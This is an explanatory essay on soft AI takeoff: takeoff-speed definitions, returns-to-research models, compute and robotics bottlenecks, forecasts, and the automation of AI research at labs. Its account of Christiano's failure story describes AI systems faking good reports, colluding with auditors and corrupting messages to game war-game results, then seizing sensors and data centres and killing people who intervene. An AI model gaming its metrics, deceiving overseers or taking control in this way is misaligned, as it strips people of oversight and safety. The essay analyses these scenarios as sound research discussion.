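# Soft takeoff: the gradual automation of AI research, engineering and factories, and the loss of human understanding

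## The soft-takeoff scenario and its terms

In a soft takeoff, artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years or decades. This happens within the ordinary economy, where firms buy the systems, workers use them and regulators argue about them. In a hard takeoff, the change takes hours to months, usually happens inside one project, and is over before the rest of society can respond.

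A soft takeoff gives people time to notice problems and fix them, so it looks safer. But during that time AI systems also take over programming, then the design of machines, then the running of plants and networks, one task after another. Each step is reasonable, because the AI systems do the task better or more cheaply than people, and no single step looks like a loss of control. At the end, people may depend on infrastructure that they can't understand, repair or run.

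### Christiano's story

The fullest early account of this scenario is a piece of fiction, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Paul Christiano published in 2021. Christiano is an AI researcher who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers.

The scenario begins with an economic boom that is making many people rich. AI assistants write code and fit AI into new lines of business. AI designers help lay out factories and the robots that go in them, while other systems run warehouses, shipping and building sites. AI investment systems invest based on forecasts and audits that AI also produced. Defence contractors design drones with AI, and the Pentagon uses it to help decide what to buy. At this stage people can still follow what is going on.

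Then the designs become too hard to judge. People looking at a proposed robot can't tell why it is better than the alternative, or how much robustness the factory gave up to reduce cost. So they judge by whether the company pays its shareholders, the products sell, and the cities survive in the war games. But these results can be misleading. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they have found that they can get a good result just by corrupting the messages coming out of it.

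People fix each of these failures. They penalise a system when a fraud later comes to light, add cameras and satellites, and audit the auditors. The fixes work, but each one adds another layer of machinery that AI builds and maintains. Before long, the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives decide what to delegate, but they can talk as if they understood their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. Nobody can tell whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons without asking another AI system. For a while people could still shut everything down, but no country dares to do it alone while a rival keeps going. Meanwhile, people are healthier and better educated than before, and happier by every measure they have.

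The story up to this point is already a complete account of lost understanding, but Christiano takes it further. His AI systems have learned to prevent any report of trouble, and eventually they do this by seizing the means of reporting. Machines corrupt the sensors and communication links, take over the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports remain excellent.

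He did not offer this as a forecast. He said that, compared with what he expects, the story has harder alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), a more competent society and a worse outcome. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also made "inner" misalignment, where a system ends up with some goal other than the one its training rewarded, a surprisingly small problem. The failure in the story is "outer" misalignment, where the systems do pursue what training rewarded, but training rewarded things looking fine. The world goes from "kind of weird" to unrecognisable in about three years, the quick end of his guess of 3 to 30.

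In the discussion that followed, the author said he expected events to become incomprehensible to people eventually, but he found the takeover less plausible. He thought it more likely that AI systems would have time to help solve alignment first.

One reader asked why an inspecting AI couldn't earn its reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that it could, if people were able to follow the explanation. The takeover therefore depends on the loss of human understanding, because it only works through plans whose danger people can't see even after someone points out every catch.

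### How slow is soft?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied many of this debate's terms, classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. The guide's author found Bostrom's argument unconvincing.

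Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford, drew the line differently, calling a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days and slow if it lasts years or decades. They would therefore call a three-year takeoff like Christiano's "slow", while Bostrom would call it "moderate". CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* notes that people use "soft" and "slow" interchangeably, and likewise "hard", "fast" and "FOOM".

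The length of a takeoff also depends on the chosen starting point. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops at 100%. He predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts later, at an AI that fully automates software engineering, and stops at one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate as 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that a lab uses its computing power as usual and no regulation slows it. A takeoff of 1.5 years would count as soft by its length, but it would be much shorter than the time it takes to plan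 and build a power station.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and likewise over eight years before it first doubles in two, and so on. This test doesn't require a definition of human-level AI. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. He reasoned that before incredibly powerful AI there will be very powerful AI, enough for, say, 50% growth a year, and that the gap between them is probably years.

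History mostly fits the pattern. In a study for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for doublings that came without an earlier one at least a quarter as fast, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records are sparse.

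*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady AI progress can fail the test. Suppose AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is the sum of the two. Set human output at 1 and AI output at *a*, and let AI output multiply by *g* every year. If we ignore ordinary growth, the first one-year doubling begins when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

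If AI output triples each year, the economy's one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% of human output to 100%. That nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Four years earlier it produced next to nothing, so the economy has grown by an eighth plus the usual few percent a year. This takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

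In reply, the test's author raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this measure from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it close to the boundary between fast and slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that "gradualist" was always a relative term.

The test is also a poor measure of lost understanding, because output figures don't show who knows how to produce the output. The figures can lag behind shifts in power, too. For example, European states ruled most of the Americas by 1700, long before growth in world output took off.

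### Speed, continuity and the number of projects

The tenfold example shows the difference between speed and continuity, which people often confuse. Speed is how quickly the rise happens. Continuity is whether it follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, and CeSIA describes it as a measure of surprise. Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep. Progress can also be slow but discontinuous, taking decades with a few sudden jumps.

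Whether one project pulls ahead or many advance together is also a separate question. A fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely because rivals have less time to catch up, but it doesn't guarantee one. In Christiano's story, takeoff is quick and fairly smooth, and many automated firms and armies compete everywhere. This competition is central to the story because it makes stopping too risky for any of them.

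*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses "takeoff" for what AI can do in a laboratory and "diffusion" for what the economy does with it. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two will stay close together, whereas those who expect a rapid one think diffusion could lag far behind. In that case, AI might take over AI research within months while people still run the power plants much as before.

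Christiano now takes something like that seriously. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), from lectures of November 2026, introduces him as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation speaking for himself. In it he says that he sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and admitting that things have moved "way faster" than he anticipated. Many informed people disagree, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects their arguments, including that AI still automates only short chunks of the research process and that research yields diminishing returns. Still, it would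 be odd to treat the soft takeoff as the default when Christiano, who wrote its best-known story, no longer does.

### Working understanding

The kind of understanding that matters for infrastructure is working understanding, which means knowing a system well enough to operate it, diagnose its faults, repair it and, at the strongest level, rebuild it. The word "understanding" on its own is too loose to test.

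The operators of a gas-fired power plant can start it from cold, match its output to what the grid needs and shut it down without damage. If one temperature sensor in the turbine's exhaust gives a different reading from its neighbours, someone has to diagnose whether a burner has clogged or the sensor has failed. To repair a clogged burner, people open the casing, replace the burner and restart the turbine with settings that suit the new part. Rebuilding the plant is much harder, because it requires casting new turbine blades, writing the control software again and knowing why the original designers chose the dimensions they did.

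Probably no single person can do all of that even today. Shift crews operate the plant and call in the manufacturer for serious work, and the manufacturer's engineers might run a night shift poorly. So the levels describe what a society can do. A society has lost a level when no group of people it can reach in time could do that work without AI. It can lose one level and keep another. A crew might start and stop a plant competently for years after the last person who could redesign its turbine had retired, and nobody would notice until the turbine needed replacing.

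In Christiano's story, roughly the only check people can still make is whether the plant produces electricity, and that check is not on the list.

### Understanding and authority

Authority is the power to decide what a system does, to overrule it or to switch it off. Like Christiano's chief executives, a plant manager has authority without understanding if she approves every recommendation from an AI controller because she can't assess any of them. If her engineers understood the plant thoroughly but the grid operator required them to leave the controls to the AI, they would have understanding without authority.

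Public argument in late 2026 is largely about authority. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* discusses the idea of planning to let AI systems take charge. It quotes an Axios reporter, relying on unnamed sources, on executives who oppose a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. That surrender would be a deliberate choice. In the soft-takeoff scenario, a handover is the transfer of one task to an AI system that then does it routinely, and these handovers can add up without anyone intending the total. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" worry that many such replacements will reduce human influence, which would also be a loss of authority, though one that nobody chose.

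The two losses reinforce each other. The manager may keep every legal right to switch the AI off, but if nobody can run the plant by hand, using that right means a blackout.

### The chain of claims

The scenario requires six claims to hold together in at least one industry that a society can't do without. None of them requires an AI system with hostile goals. A software fault, a cyberattack or a supplier that withdraws its service would be enough to expose the loss of human understanding.

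1. AI ability rises over years, slowly enough for ordinary firms to adopt the systems as they improve. A leap within weeks inside one laboratory would bring other dangers, and would find people still running the factories.
2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at the work in question: writing software (including the software of AI itself), designing machines, running plants. If they stall as assistants, people stay in practice.
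3. Organisations hand the work over, and keep doing so after they notice what they are losing. Firms or regulators that turn down profitable automation to keep their staff competent would be evidence against this.
4. People who stop doing the work lose the skill, which is deskilling, and newcomers who never did it fail to acquire it, which is never-skilling. Drills and simulators might prevent both.
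5. The knowledge does not survive somewhere else, whether in manuals, in other countries' plants or in AI tutors that could teach it back. The claim is strongest for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by practice and contact and never fully write down.
6. When the automation fails, people cannot relearn the work before the damage becomes severe. A city can go without running water for days, and training someone to run a waterworks takes a good deal longer. Every crew that has gone back to manual operation in time counts against this claim.

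## What makes the pace gradual or sudden

The first claim in the chain, that AI ability rises over years, depends mostly on one feedback loop. AI companies use their own systems to do AI research, and better systems do more of that research, which produces still better systems. Other technologies also help to improve themselves. Engineers, for example, have long designed new computer chips with software that runs on old ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may differ in how much of the work it can take over. People still have to design new chips, however fast the old ones are, whereas AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them.

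In Bostrom's description of the loop, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort doubles while difficulty stays the same, progress is twice as fast, but if both double, the rate doesn't change. The pace therefore depends on whether AI's growing contribution increases the effort faster than discoveries get harder. We can't tell from the ratio alone, because nobody has units for either quantity.

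### Returns to research

Economists and forecasters have since replaced the ratio with something they can try to measure, a returns parameter *r*. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets out of a given stock of chips. Let *E* be cumulative research effort, all the work anyone has put into improving the software. If *S* is proportional to *E* to the power *r*, then efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

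Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so they add research effort at a rate proportional to *S*. To double *S*, they have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but the researchers work through it twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last.

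If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the previous one, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes about 11% less time. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes about 35% longer, even with twice the workforce. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
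|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years | never |
| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.9 | 6, 4.3, 3.1 | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

When *r* is below 1, the feedback loop fades. When it is above 1, the loop in theory speeds up without limit, but real software can only improve so far. For example, a program that already gets half of what a chip can deliver can improve at most twofold. At *r* = 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after efficiency has risen a millionfold, and *r* would have to stay at that level throughout the rise. At *r* = 1.9, a rise of about 130-fold is enough. A loop with *r* slightly above 1 could therefore look like ordinary steady progress for years.

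An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee a soft takeoff, because *r* describes how the pace changes after automation, and automation can also make the pace jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. Extra researchers duplicate each other's work, so a thousand times as many won't do a thousand times as much research. But if automation made research only ten times faster, every time in the table would shrink to a tenth. Even at *r* = 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the first doubling would take 18 days and ten doublings would take less than three years.

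*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the same two effects. Its model has a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. Higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without changing whether the loop feeds itself. In a version with several research organisations, improvements that spread between them can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. So many competing firms that copy one another, as in Christiano's story, might be enough for a runaway loop, without a single secret project.

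### How large is *r*?

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so every estimate extrapolates from research that people did. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made *r* central to the debate in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group, by asking what would happen after full automation. Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress.

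In the simple model above, an *r* above 1 is not enough to produce that result. If the first doubling takes six months, 1.5 years is possible only with *r* at the top of its range. At *r* = 1.2, the first doubling would have to take little more than two months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the return to research at about 1. They divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, assuming that each grows roughly threefold a year. They then calculate how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. In their data, multiplying effective computing power by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points, so those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or about 15% a point.

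The real gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even this fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, works out at a 9% gain per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

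That conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. One estimate they list, by Ho, is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Putting that number in the same formula gives a return to research of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7% a point, which the 9% would exceed. Other evidence suggests a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower than 1. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

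The newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), splits *r* in two. Tadepalli objects to the usual model because it treats enough copies of a weak researcher as a match for a brilliant one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the research output from each unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each needs its own return above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving only capability means the company spreads the same chips over more tasks.

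His central estimate is 3.45 for the capability return (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the efficiency return (0.45 to 2.52). When he draws values at random from these ranges, an explosion follows in 49% of cases. That share is zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% is not the probability of a hard takeoff. The condition describes where the process ends up if its trends continue, not when, and Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require. His result is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is too weak at present, because he asked whether it would eventually run away. With central estimates between about 1 and 1.9 and such wide intervals, the data are consistent with both a loop that fades and one that runs away.

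### Fixed computing power

AI research requires testing ideas, which usually means training models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training runs of its models. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold and the number of chips for experiments stays the same, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments.

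How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reaches opposite answers with two models. In the baseline model, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The other model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. In that model the two are strong complements, so extra thinking achieves little without proportionally more chips. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work in the largest AI models. Researchers have extrapolated successfully from very small models before, but some improvements appear only in large ones.

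Training time also limits the pace, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for the run to finish. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that at high research speeds, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit. Companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how much this can improve a model.

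### Work that does not speed up

Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, and AI does 80 days' worth of it 50 times faster, in 1.6 days. The other 20 days of work still take 20 days, so the project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would go only five times faster, because those 20 days would remain.

Raising the automated share speeds up the project much more. With 95 of the 100 days automated at the same speed, the project goes about 14 times faster, and with 99 it goes about 34 times faster. Going from 80% to 99% therefore adds more speed than going from zero to 80%. Bottlenecks are usually an argument for a gradual takeoff, and they do slow the pace for most of the way. Near the end, however, they make the takeoff more sudden, because each further task that AI takes over removes a large part of the remaining delay.

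This arithmetic also ignores that people can often work around the remaining 20 days. A researcher who used to spend a week choosing the best experiment might run a thousand mediocre ones if they cost nothing. Tadepalli allows for such substitution in his model, setting its strength at 0.61, where 0 would give the strict arithmetic above. With 80% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research could go at most 5 times faster under the strict arithmetic and at most about 62 times faster under his formula. A modest-looking change in one assumption raises the ceiling by a factor of twelve, and there is little direct evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would constrain the rest.

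*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, then is no use until someone builds a taller robot. On this view, AI research would advance in spurts. Each new model would make a batch of easy improvements, and progress would then slow while people worked on the harder ones.

Automation is probably easiest where a computer can check the answer. An AI agent can test within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, but finding out whether a new turbine design lasts twenty years takes much longer. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, for instance in software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

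### Mines, factories and robots

New software can be used the day it is finished, but new hardware has to wait for factories, which take years to build, and for the power plants that supply them. In Davidson's takeoff speeds report, the source of the three-year estimate in the previous section, unlimited AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of physical capital and the level of technology stay fixed, because even a well-planned house needs bricks. Davidson doesn't assume a constant lag between AI ability and its economic effects, since firms may adopt more advanced systems more quickly. In that case, the economy could change faster than AI ability itself.

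Local opposition can add to the lag. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also published by Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to overcome the lag. They estimate that AI models become about ten times as efficient to run each year and that the stock of chips for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these could multiply AI research effort by 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Starting from the point where AI and people contribute equally, a year of growth at these rates would make the total about 13 times as large. They argue that this would compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, though fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug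 development, would speed up less. Their forecast assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing, whereas the estimates of *r* do not.

They then expect industry to grow extremely fast, in what Forethought calls an "industrial explosion". Today a firm that doubles its factories also needs more workers, and workers take about twenty years to raise and train. If robots did all the physical work, factories would make the workers too. Output could go into more mines, power plants, factories and robots, and the time this whole complex takes to copy itself would limit growth. Industry would grow 32-fold in a decade if copying took two years, and about a thousandfold if it took one.

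The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the dispute is about the copying time. Better designs would shorten it, while poorer ores and scarcer building sites would lengthen it. The balance between these effects raises the same question as *r*, but for physical resources instead of software. The argument also requires robots that can do every job in the loop, since one job that only people can do brings back the need for workers. An Epoch AI study examines how fast robot production could grow by comparing it with past surges in demand and with the supply of components. The study mostly sets aside robots that build robots, though Epoch AI accepts that they would eventually become crucial.

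### Cotra's milestones

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, measures automation in a sector by imagining how output would change if either the people or the machines disappeared. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, she points out that if nobody could do farm work, every tractor would stand still and output would fall to zero. The same has always been true of every other major sector. She calls machines adequate once they could produce something in a sector without people, however slowly. They reach parity when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has passed that point, since a human partner now adds nothing to a strong program.

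People can come to depend almost completely on machines that still can't work without people. Farm yields, for example, would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, yet the machines are nowhere near adequate to run a farm on their own.

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything involved in making and running AI systems, including chip factories and power plants. She thinks research is close to adequacy. She expects that AI agents would get catastrophically stuck within weeks if they had to take over all of it today, but she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they could already keep it going, though poorly. She expects adequacy in research within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that.

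For production, Cotra reasons that AI systems from the end of this process would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a related milestone, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without people, and considers it plausible within 5 to 10 years.

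The year from parity to supremacy is the shortest interval in this timetable and the least well supported. It assumes that millions of AI researchers would greatly speed up progress. If progress is limited by the supply of chips for experiments, or if *r* is well below 1, this step could take a decade, and production would come later too.

### Lee's reply

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thought this more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

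His main evidence is that delivery robots have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the interview, he visited a university campus where Starship's robots, small boxes on wheels that drive at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that maintenance took too much labour for a business with thin margins. Self-driving cars have also spread slowly. Ten years ago, the software of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but he thinks it will be years before most taxis are driverless.

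Lee expects worse delays with humanoid robots because they have to be durable. Nobody will buy a robot, however clever, if its elbow motor wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee estimates that going from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. Meanwhile, firms will buy simpler machines that are bolted to the floor and do most of a job, and will hire a person for the rest.

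Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but that these are useless mainly because of poor software, which better AI would quickly fix. She also thinks there is a non-negligible chance that superintelligent AI would skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. The interviewer, Clara Collier, added that automating a chip factory pays far better than automating lunch. Lee wondered whether people are what limits a chip factory, and whether AI would have its workers' unwritten know-how.

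The dispute is partly about how many robots are needed. If factories made 10,000 humanoids a year and doubled their output every year, they would pass a million a year after seven years and 100 million a year after 14. Cotra thinks that millions of robots plus a few thousand people might sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size, so steady doubling would produce enough robots by roughly her date. Lee thinks the economy has far too many scattered jobs for that to be enough, such as working at a mine in Chile or crawling under a house to connect a cable. If he's right, 10 years is too short even with yearly doubling from today.

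Lee's record on robots is a better guide than Cotra's timetable to how quickly machines spread once they work, because his cases are real products with known repair bills. His cases are weaker evidence about a world in which engineering goes ten times faster. Lee and Cotra also disagree about how fast such a world could discover new technology.

People could lose their working understanding even if Lee's slower forecast is right. When Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, he agreed that AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace human bodies. The AI would make all the high-level decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions. Lee hopes that people would refuse. Tens of millions of people would still be indispensable in that society, but they might understand almost nothing of what they were doing.

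### Forecasts and what would separate them

Forecasters who follow AI coding have mostly moved their predicted dates earlier. They rely heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026, forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an AI system needs, at 80% success, before it can fully automate coding, from three years of human work to one year. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

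Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised its estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%.

None of these is a forecast of a hard takeoff, because an AI system could build its successor without help and each successor could still take longer to build than the last. A survey that METR published in August 2025 addressed the pace more directly. Respondents estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, by 2029, in the growth of effective computing power, which combines chips with software efficiency. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%.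 Those estimates are more than a year old and predate the coding results that changed Kokotajlo's view.

The most useful number for judging whether progress will run away would be the growth of software efficiency compared with the effort that goes into it. More data on coding won't settle the question, since a company can automate all of its coding and still have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while all his other inputs together would remove 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could narrow that range by reporting what they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers. If efficiency kept rising at the same rate in a year when a company added AI researchers but no chips for experiments, the case for a computing bottleneck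 would be much weaker.

A company could run a practical version of Cotra's adequacy test by giving AI agents a research programme for several weeks without human help and seeing whether they get stuck. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That figure can't replace the test, because the remaining 74% might include the work that everything else depends on.

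Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots factories make and whether the robots' hands improve. Lee would also watch the cost of buying and repairing them. If robots advance quickly but few of them are humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would give that less weight and look instead at the total number of people needed to keep today's AI systems running, which she guesses is in the tens of millions. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain, from the mine to the data centre, and track how that number falls. The same map could include how many of those people could still do their jobs if the AI stopped giving them instructions, a number that might fall much sooner.

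## How AI takes over AI research and software

AI companies were among the first to hand much of their skilled work to AI, so any loss of understanding should appear there before factories or power plants. They also publish figures on the change, which few industries do. Nearly all the available figures come from the companies themselves, and their own AI models produced some of them.

### One research task from start to finish

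In April 2026, Anthropic published a research project that agents running on its Claude models had carried out almost alone. The project tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People will be in the weak model's position if AI systems become more capable than they are. In such experiments, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones. The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that scores 70% after learning from the weak model has recovered half of the gap.

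According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

People chose the question and wrote the rule for scoring the answers. Across AI research, people have kept more control over choosing the question than over any other step, though Anthropic has some evidence that models are improving at smaller choices of direction. Anthropic showed Claude models the work leading up to 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when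 the researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

The agents designed every experiment in the project, which is still unusual. One Anthropic employee said that people normally have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

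AI also writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies' reports cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Agents then run the experiments and adjust them, and they are extremely good at this when the goal is to improve a number. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to speed up the program without changing what it computes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

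People and AI share the work of interpreting results. In the supervision project, the agents compared findings with each other, but the method they found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and no one could have learned that from a 97% score. Checking usually starts with AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before the code is merged. People also review the changes, but they can no longer keep up with the volume.

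### How much of the work AI leads

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that this was true even at Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments, so the prediction was roughly right there, though late.

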